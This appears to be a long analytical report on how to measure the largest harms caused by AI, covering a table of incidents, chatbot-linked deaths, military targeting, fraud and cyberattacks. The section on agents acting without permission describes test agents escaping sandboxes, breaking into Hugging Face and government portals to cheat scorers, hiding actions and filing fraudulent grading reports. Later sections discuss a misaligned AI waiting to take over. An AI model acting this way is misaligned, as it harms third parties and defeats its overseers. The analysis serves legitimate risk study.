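A test on a small network can overstate or understate what a model could do, because a small network offers an intruder fewer ways in but is easier to search. Supplying the laboratory can similarly skew a trial in either direction when the question is uplift instead of H. It makes success look too easy for both groups, but the trial also misses any help AI would have given people in organising the work beforehand.

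The network tests seem more likely to overstate the damage a present model could do to a well-run organisation, while the novice trial seems more likely to understate what a skilled person could do with one. Success in the network tests is also closer to real harm. An intruder who controls a company's network can often steal or destroy its data straight away, whereas a person who has produced a harmless virus in someone else's laboratory is still a long way from causing an epidemic.

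Passing a test is also stronger evidence than failing one. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can do so under those conditions, but a model that fails may only have had the wrong instructions or too little time. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Once a model passes a test every time, the test can't measure further improvement. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy test, which could not distinguish between OpenAI's best models the first time they tried it.

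## The largest documented harms so far

A model that breaks into a simulated company harms no one, so the damage AI has done so far has to be measured from real incidents. The total depends on which incidents are counted. AI systems have caused very few deaths by themselves since 2016, but thousands of people may have died in events where AI was in use.

### What counts as harm from AI

News reports often confuse three claims about AI's role in a harm. AI *caused* the harm if its output or action led to it and no person chose that outcome. AI *contributed* if it made the harm more likely or larger but human decisions were also necessary. AI was *present* if somebody was using it but nobody has shown that it made a difference.

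When AI contributed, the useful question is how much. Epidemiologists have a measure for this, the attributable fraction. If P₁ is the chance of the harm with AI and P₀ the chance without it, AI's share is

(P₁ − P₀) / P₁

If AI raises the chance that a bombing campaign hits a school by mistake from 2% to 3%, AI's share of the cause of such a mistake is one-third. Investigators rarely know either probability, because nobody can run the same campaign twice. Juries sometimes have to divide the blame anyway, though a share of the blame need not match a share of the cause. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned Tesla one-third of the responsibility for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a 22-year-old woman. It assigned the other two-thirds to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone.

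Which harm is largest also depends on what counts as AI. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software followed fixed rules and reacted to readings from a single faulty sensor, so few people would call it AI. If it did count, the crashes would have the highest firm death toll in the table below.

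The table gives the largest publicly known cases in each class, along with some borderline ones.

| Class | Date | Case | Size | AI's role | Evidence for that role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | March 2025 | Xiaomi car crash, China | 3 deaths | Contributed | Good |
| Chatbots | August 2025 | Killing and suicide, Connecticut | 2 deaths | Contributed, by the family's account | Moderate |
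| Chatbots | February 2026 | Tumbler Ridge shootings, Canada | 8 victims killed | Present | Weak |
| Military targeting | 2023–24 | Israeli strikes in Gaza | Unknown, possibly very large | Contributed, disputed | Weak on the number |
| Military targeting | February 2026 | School in Minab, Iran | About 156 deaths | Contributed, disputed | Moderate |
| Institutions | 2013–19 | Dutch childcare benefits | Tens of thousands of families | Contributed | Strong |
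| Institutions | 2015–19 | Robodebt, Australia | About 433,000 people, A$1.76 billion in false debts | None (simple automation) | Strong |
| Fraud | January 2024 | Arup, Hong Kong | $25.6 million | Contributed | Strong |
| Trading | August 2012 | Knight Capital, United States | About $440 million | None (simple automation) | Strong |
| Directed cyberattack | December 2025 to January 2026 | Mexican government agencies | 150 gigabytes of data | Contributed | Moderate |
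| Unauthorised agents | July 2026 | Hugging Face | Internal data and credentials | Caused | Very strong |

### Cars and chatbots

In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, with Autopilot switched on, drove into the side of a lorry. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Her death is one of the clearest cases of AI causing a death on a road, but American accident investigators mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. A crash in China involving a Xiaomi car killed three students. According to Xiaomi, the car was steering itself at 116 km/h when it detected an obstacle and warned the driver, who took over seconds before the impact.

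Each of these crashes killed few people, partly because a car holds few, but the total is higher. In 2024 the American road-safety regulator linked at least 13 fatal crashes to drivers misusing Autopilot in ways that Tesla could have foreseen. Such a count leaves out any crashes that the same systems prevented, and it depends on good records of whether the driver or the system was in control. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a recent fatal crash into a house in Texas where the driver reportedly said that driver assistance was on. Drivers have an obvious reason to claim this, and the car's own data are much better evidence.

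AI's contribution is harder to establish when someone dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of every billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, so the fact that someone used a chatbot is weak evidence that it contributed to their death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to support his belief that people were plotting against him. He had published some of the conversations,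 so there is fairly good evidence that the chatbot reinforced his delusions, but it is much less certain whether he would have killed anyone without it.

Chatbots have also come up in investigations of mass shootings. Atherton lists an allegation that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University, where two people died. The Tumbler Ridge shootings killed more people, but the known link to AI is weaker. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account months earlier over violent content and had not told the police. That raises a serious question about OpenAI's decision, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made the attack more likely.

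### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156, including 120 children.

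Some earlier counts were higher. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths in March, and *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reported at least 175 in April. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. About 156 seems the best-supported figure, since two of the most recent counts nearly agree on it.

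The American government had still not published its findings in late November. According to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Airwars notes that the United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an adjacent Revolutionary Guard base.

American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data. The system included Anthropic's Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People therefore suspected AI from the start.

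Early reports mostly blamed the strike on human error rather than AI. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* cites anonymous officials who told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and human error was more probable. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the base had probably been on a target list that analysts built up over decades. The analysts missed that its walls had changed and that the school had its own entrance. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make that mistake, because comparing satellite images or even searching the internet could have revealed the school.

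Later reports attributed a larger role to AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The officials listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as factors. The headline overstates what they said, since AI was only one of the four.

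The early and late accounts conflict less than they seem to. People apparently put the school on the target list, and it is unclear why nobody removed it. Years earlier, an analyst had written a note about changes at the site, but The Decoder reports that targeting staff missed it because their computer systems were not connected. According to CNN's sources, cited by The New Arab, the targeting software displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, but people ignored them for "expediency".

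AI may have contributed by increasing the pace of the strikes. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 125 people an eight-hour shift, and the office responsible for preventing such mistakes had lost much of its staff. Without AI, commanders would probably have hit fewer targets that day, but a Revolutionary Guard base might well have been among them. AI's share of the Minab deaths could be close to zero or quite large, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

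American forces have also made mistakes of this size without AI. Crootof mentions a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. In 1988 the warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and in 1991 American bombs killed more than 400 people in a Baghdad air-raid shelter. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from assumptions nobody questions. He thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

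AI may have caused many more deaths in the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. By the time of the report, the war had killed more than 30,000 people, according to Gaza's health ministry. If Lavender was decisive in even 1% of those deaths, it accounts for about twice as many as died in Minab. This may be the largest death toll from AI so far, but it is also one of the least certain because outsiders can't check the percentage.

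### Two welfare scandals

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received. Families lost homes and jobs, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to decide whose claims officials should examine, and one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model contributed to the harm by helping to select the victims, but officials ordered the repayments, under a law they interpreted so strictly that a missing signature could cost a family tens of thousands of euros.

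Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed more people with much simpler software. It compared welfare payments with tax records by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and was unemployed in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had correctly claimed benefits. The government sent debt notices based on these averages until November 2019. A royal commission later heard from families who connected relatives' suicides to the scheme.

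Robodebt's software only did arithmetic, so the harm it caused is not an AI harm on any reasonable definition. But it shows how little the size of a harm may depend on capability. Staff examined about 20,000 cases a year before the scheme, and by late 2016 the government was sending 20,000 letters a week. Like the ten-line program with control of nuclear missiles, the software was dangerous because of the authority people had given it.

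### Fraud and automated trading

In 2019 criminals reportedly cloned the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of a British energy company to send them about $243,000. The largest well-documented fraud of this kind happened in January 2024. An employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call in which the finance director and other colleagues were all fakes, and made 15 transfers worth $25.6 million before checking with head office.

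A fraud in 2020 may have been larger. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates said criminals used a cloned voice to obtain $35 million from a company, but the public evidence is little more than a short court filing. Atherton also lists a platform, reportedly based on AI, whose criminal customers took in $75 million. That figure covers whole networks over a long period, and nobody knows how much they would have made without AI. It is a twentieth of what hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

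In most of these frauds, AI did something criminals could already do by other means, since people have impersonated company bosses by email for many years. But the Arup employee was suspicious of the first message, and the video call overcame that suspicion, so AI probably accounts for a large share of that loss.

Automated trading has lost more money at once. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital installed new software that accidentally switched on some old code, and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Most of the programs in such episodes follow fixed rules, so they are AI only on a very broad definition. The property company Zillow is a better example because it used machine learning to estimate house prices. It bought thousands of homes for more than it could sell them for, and in late 2021 wrote down their value by $304 million in one quarter. AI was again only part of the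 cause, because managers had chosen to buy so many homes so quickly. An agent that handles money can lose it more directly. Atherton records a May 2026 case in which someone reportedly tricked a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok into handing over tokens worth $200,000.

### Cyberattacks that people directed

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The group got into only a small number of its targets, and Claude sometimes reported finding secrets that were public or passwords that did not work. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate the damage, and some security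 researchers complained that it had published too little for anyone to check its account.

The breach of Mexican government agencies appears to have had larger consequences. The security company Gambit reported in February 2026 that someone had used Claude for about a month to steal 150 gigabytes of data, including about 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. Some of the agencies said they had found no sign of a breach. If Gambit's account is right, this is among the largest data thefts in which AI did much of the work. It is still far smaller than the 2013 theft of data on 3 billion Yahoo accounts, which was done without AI.

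Other cases followed in 2026. A researcher quoted in VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* recovered logs that describe the compromise of at least 14 companies, with Claude doing most of the operational work under a person's general instructions. The report gives little detail about what the victims lost. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn. The rise involved many attacks on poorly protected organisations, none of which is known to have caused damage close to NotPetya's $10 billion.

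An attacker who breaks into 14 companies with an AI agent might have broken into five without it, or into the same 14 more slowly. The share of the work that AI does is therefore a poor measure of how much of the harm it causes.

### Agents that acted without permission

The strongest evidence that AI has caused harm by itself comes from the summer of 2026, when agents broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had asked them to. The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an environment that was meant to be sealed. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, took over parts of Hugging Face's systems.

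Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 700 agents took part. The agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat without being detected.

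The known damage was modest. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, some passwords and limited internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they altered the models and data that the public uses. The company detected the intrusion itself and had to rebuild machines and replace passwords. The agents had administrator-level control of a group of servers, so the damage was limited partly because of what they were after.

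OpenAI missed several chances to notice earlier what its agents were doing. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and staff decided not to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, they closed one route out and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

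Other cases took longer to come to light.

| Target | When agents acted | When OpenAI identified it | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | Agent read non-public files |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | One unauthorised payment |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July (main phase) | 20 July | Passwords, code and internal data exposed |

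Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the Australian case through documents tabled in parliament. An agent researching medical spending got into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported the breach to Services Australia 83 days later, on 10 September, in a message to an inbox for tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after that. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

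The political reaction was large relative to the known damage. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and that three other government systems might also have been compromised. The government has set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. The agent had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about its findings.

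Anthropic also said that its models had hacked three organizations during testing. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). In a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 documented actions of this kind, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute said that no harm resulted from Mythos 5's actions.

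People also contributed to these cases. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blame preventable weaknesses in the test environments, and developers had relaxed the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. But no person chose the targets or wanted the intrusions, so it is reasonable to say AI caused them.

Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something an evaluator would consider a problem. Most of these incidents are not known to have harmed anyone, and the total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Companies run so many tests that even rare misbehaviour produces many incidents. If a model misbehaves in 1.5% of a million runs, there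 are 15,000 incidents. Real intrusions are much rarer, with Anthropic's three cases coming to about one in every 47,000 runs, or at most a few dozen per million. Some cases did affect the public, including one in which OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

### The largest harms in 2016 and in 2026

The largest death toll from a single road crash involving driver assistance rose from one in 2016 to three in 2025. No death linked to a modern chatbot was known in 2016, and the best-supported case since then involves two deaths. Military targeting has changed the most. Nobody had publicly connected AI to a mistaken strike in 2016, but by 2026 AI was a possible factor in about 156 deaths at one school, and perhaps in far more in Gaza.

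Robodebt and the Dutch scandal both began before 2017, and no later case that depends on modern AI is known to have harmed as many people. Knight Capital's 2012 loss is still larger than any single trading loss clearly traced to AI.

The loss from a single fraud using AI imitation rose about a hundredfold, from $243,000 in a 2019 case to about $25 million in the Arup case of 2024. Losses may have reached that scale by 2020, if the $35 million case from that year is genuine, and no larger single fraud has become public since Arup. In cyberattacks, AI went from a minor aid to doing most of the work by 2025, but the costliest attack on record was in 2017.

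The kinds of unauthorised action AI systems take have changed more than the known harm from them. In 2016 the best-known example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day because it posted racist messages on Twitter. By 2026 AI agents were breaking into companies and government websites, and sometimes no one noticed for months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face breach the most severe incident the company had seen. The breach is not known to have injured anyone, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has published an estimate of its cost.

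## What the record can and cannot say about the worst case

The largest known harms from AI depend on capability, but also on which incidents people record, how widely people use AI, and whether anyone has tried to do the worst that a system allows. Plotting those harms against capability therefore does not reliably show how the worst possible harm grows.

### How incidents reach a database

Counts of AI incidents have risen quickly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which lists 149 for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Researchers often use the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. It added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 in the following three months.

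Atherton, who edits the database, warns that clusters in it don't measure how often harms happen. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, where about one in 5,000 of the world's people live. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local news. The earlier batch included older cases that Atherton found partly through concentrated searches outside the English-language press.

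*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If 70% of harms passed each filter, only 12% would pass all six. If growing interest in AI raised the pass rate at two filters to 90%, the number of recorded harms would rise by about 65% even if the number of actual harms stayed the same.

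Sudden, dramatic harms are the most likely to pass these filters, and slow harms to poor or remote people are the least likely. A list of the deadliest single events is therefore probably more complete than a count of all incidents. But the list could still miss a large harm that nobody can trace to AI. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 began in a laboratory, so a pandemic that someone created with AI's help might never enter the database.

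### Whether incidents are getting more severe

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of the database's incidents. It reports that the number with moderate or high severity in several categories has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Stanford's count of all incidents rose by 56% over the same period. If the two counts are comparable, serious incidents became a somewhat larger share of the total.

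Severity is hard to rate, however. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently read reports of ten incidents and rated each for ten kinds of harm. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

Here D is the average squared difference between the two reviewers' ratings. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.31, which researchers conventionally call "fair". Their average squared difference was 69% of what would be expected by chance.

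Several language models matched the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but that is a low standard, and ten incidents is a very small sample. Random errors matter much more for a maximum, which depends on a single incident, than for a trend based on hundreds of incidents, where they tend to cancel out.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, suggests that incidents per unit of use are falling while the most severe incidents are getting worse. Its examples run from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. These are some evidence of a rise in severity for chatbots, but not for AI as a whole, because a self-driving car had already killed someone in 2018. Far more people were also using chatbots by 2025, which may explain part of the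 rise.

### What wider use does to the largest harm

Suppose AI's capability stays the same but people use it ten times as much, and ten times as many harmful events follow. The largest harm will probably grow, because there are more chances for something unusually bad to happen. How much it grows depends on how common very large harms are compared with small ones. For many kinds of disaster, a reasonable approximation is

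P(harm > x) = (x₀/x)^α

where x₀ is the smallest harm counted and α is the tail exponent. A low α means a "heavy tail", in which enormous harms are rare but not extremely rare. Among n events, the expected number larger than x is n(x₀/x)^α. The largest event is typically near the size at which that number equals one, so

largest harm ≈ x₀ n^(1/α)

With ten times as many events, the largest harm is therefore 10 times as large if α is 1, and about 3 times as large if α is 2. For deaths in terrorist attacks, Aaron Clauset and colleagues estimated in 2007 that α was about 1.4, which would make the largest harm about 5 times as large.

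Nobody knows α for AI. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) analyses how heavy tails can arise when random fluctuations push a system past a critical point. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses an exponential distribution in its simplest case, which makes very large losses much rarer. Under that distribution, ten times as many events would add only about 2.3 times the average loss to the largest loss.

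The formula also gives the growth in events that would explain a new record by itself.

| Record | Growth in the record | Growth in events needed if α = 1 | If α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in one crash involving driver assistance, 2016 to 2025 | 3 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| Loss from one fraud using AI imitation, 2019 to 2024 | 100 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Wider use could easily explain the first record. It might also explain the second, since hardly any criminals were cloning voices in 2019. But the Arup fraud in 2024 relied on a video call with faked colleagues, which would have been far harder to produce five years earlier. Greater capability probably also contributed.

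Luck makes the records even less informative. If α is 1, the largest of n events has a 90% chance of falling between a third of the formula's value and about 20 times that value. Two periods with equally dangerous AI and equal use could easily have largest events that differ tenfold in size. If use doubles every year, about half of all events so far happened in the latest year, so there is about an even chance that the largest one did too, even if AI hasn't become any more dangerous.

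### Separating use from capability

The obvious first step is to divide harm by use. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this for self-driving cars in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, because California requires companies to report their collisions and the miles their test cars drive. They also examined 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated from July 2014 to February 2025. The number of incidents was roughly flat, 96% were negligible or minor, and a severity-weighted measure rose slightly.

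Few other uses of AI have such good records. Abraham and colleagues estimated the use of AI for fake videos from the number of people who had bookmarked the main programs on GitHub. This is a much poorer measure, since one user might make a single video and another thousands.

A rate per mile or per video is also a poor guide to the largest harm. Comparing the whole range of severities would be more useful. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 incidents cost more than a million dollars. If use grows tenfold and 100 of 10,000 incidents cost that much, the share of severe incidents has not changed. If 500 do, incidents have become more severe, but the reason may be that companies gave their agents access to larger bank accounts, not that the agents became more capable.

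The best comparison would be between an older and a newer model in the same period, with the same access and similar users. AISI's simulated networks come close, but ordinary use rarely does, because people tend to replace old models with new ones. Often nobody knows which model was involved in an incident. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

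Use also depends partly on capability, since people use AI more when it gets better, so some of the effect of wider use is an indirect effect of capability. The distinction still matters because a million extra users can raise the largest harm on record without changing H.

### The crew that waits

The record can also make AI look safer than it is. Safeguards may have stopped an attack that would otherwise have worked, or nobody may have wanted to attempt one. Suppose a system gave a determined attacker a 10% chance of killing a million people, and one attacker tried each year. There would still be a 35% chance of ten years without a disaster.

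A misaligned system might also wait. In an online exchange from around the time of GPT-3, one participant compared this to a mutiny. A captain suspects the crew may rebel but sees no failed attempts, because the mutineers keep quiet until enough sailors dislike the captain and know that the others do too. The balance of power shifts gradually, but the first open rebellion may succeed.

The argument concerns three separate abilities, all of which could improve smoothly: taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would work. If AI becomes able to take over only after it has become good at deceiving people and judging its chances, it will have no reason to try early. A smooth rise in capability therefore doesn't guarantee a series of failed attempts.

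Human plotters are often worse at choosing when to act than the analogy suggests. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, and about half failed. Plotters misjudge their support, or act early for fear of being exposed. An AI might judge better, but it could face similar pressure to act early if it expected its developers to retrain or replace it.

The chance of an early warning depends heavily on how different AI systems are from one another. Suppose there are 50 misaligned systems, each with a 5% chance of acting too early and revealing itself. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 92%. If all 50 are copies that make the same judgement, the chance is only 5%. Copies might also coordinate, so that the first attempt anyone sees involves all of them.

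The other participant in the exchange accepted that a failed takeover might not come first, but expected plenty of smaller warnings. This participant's rough guesses were a 90% chance of an AI committing something like embezzlement, a 60% chance of an AI causing major damage, such as secretly blowing up a building, and a 20% chance of a failed takeover, which would be the most useful warning. The participant was assuming that progress would be gradual and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AI could do such things.

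People who misuse AI have much less reason to wait for overwhelming power than an AI system that is hiding its aims. MIT classifies about half of reported incidents as intentional, mostly fraud and other deception. So human misuse will probably reveal some dangerous abilities early. But a terrorist attack that used AI would not show whether another system was hiding its aims.

### Whether to expect warning disasters

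*Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a clear warning is unlikely. Its argument is that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, and an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any visible disaster would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. After an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, for instance, developers could say that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

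The essay also argues that developers probably could not learn as much from a disaster as engineers usually do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA worked out the probable cause and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers can seldom trace bad behaviour to a particular part of a model, so they mostly retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

The claim about a tenth of the planet is fair, but a warning can be much smaller, as the history of air crashes shows. Some writers in 2026 also argued that warnings had become more likely than older theories suggested. Developers replace models often, which gives a misaligned model a reason to act early, and its uneven abilities make it more likely to bungle the attempt.

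Others replied that a disaster would lead to restrictions only if people could see that AI had caused it and it happened early enough for them to respond. A cyberattack on a power grid might instead lead governments to buy more AI for defence.

By 2026 there was plenty of evidence of misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 cases by May in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents had tried to hide what they had done. The Hugging Face intrusion followed in July. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the most severe AI attack yet seen and says it deserves more attention than it has received. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says people had ignored nearly all the possible warnings of the previous nine months.

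In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the intrusion, calls it a major warning and perhaps the last clear one. She felt it was more than halfway from the cheating that agents had done six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal impression on a scale without units, so it is hard to test. In August, she forecast more specifically that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company.

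These incidents count against the strictest version of the mutiny argument, in which misaligned systems show no sign of misalignment until they can win. They count much less against the claim that a system seeking power would wait. Cotra notes that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Suppose such incidents were 80% likely in a world where a failed takeover comes before a successful one, and 50% likely in a world where it doesn't. Someone who had thought the two worlds equally likely should then raise the probability of the first only modestly, from 50% to about 62%.

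Even the best-known case may contain more than anyone has found. Semafor reports that three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and needed AI to help them read the material. But the Australian government began planning legislation after a breach with little known harm, which suggests that governments may respond without a mass-casualty disaster.

### What 272 experts expected

Experts expect much larger harms than any in the record. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for each of 24 risks over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more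 than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments took no further precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The table lists four of the risks they rated most severe.

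| Risk | No further precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

A million deaths is about 6,400 times the toll at the school in Minab. The gap in money may be smaller than it looks. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of these risks already cost more than that every year. If losses add up over the period, $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. The estimates therefore cover a whole category of harm, whereas H covers one attempt.

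The percentages also can't be combined as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues caution that the risks are probably correlated and that they did not ask for a combined figure.

There are good reasons to think the experts' numbers are too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. The experts also disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. Experts had predicted that about five times as many novices would complete Hong and colleagues' laboratory tasks with AI as actually did.

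Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these are for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people instead of one million. With a heavy tail, a disaster 800 times as large is 800^α times less likely. A 10% chance of a million deaths would then imply a chance of 800 million deaths of about 0.35% if α is 0.5 and about 0.01% if α is 1. The two sets of figures could therefore both be right, although the experts' 10% also includes catastrophes that kill nobody.

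The past decade without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the experts are too pessimistic. If the risk matched their highest estimate, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe in five years, there would be a 62% chance of going ten years without one. If the risk were a tenth of that, the chance would be 96%. AI was also far less capable for most of the past decade than it is now.
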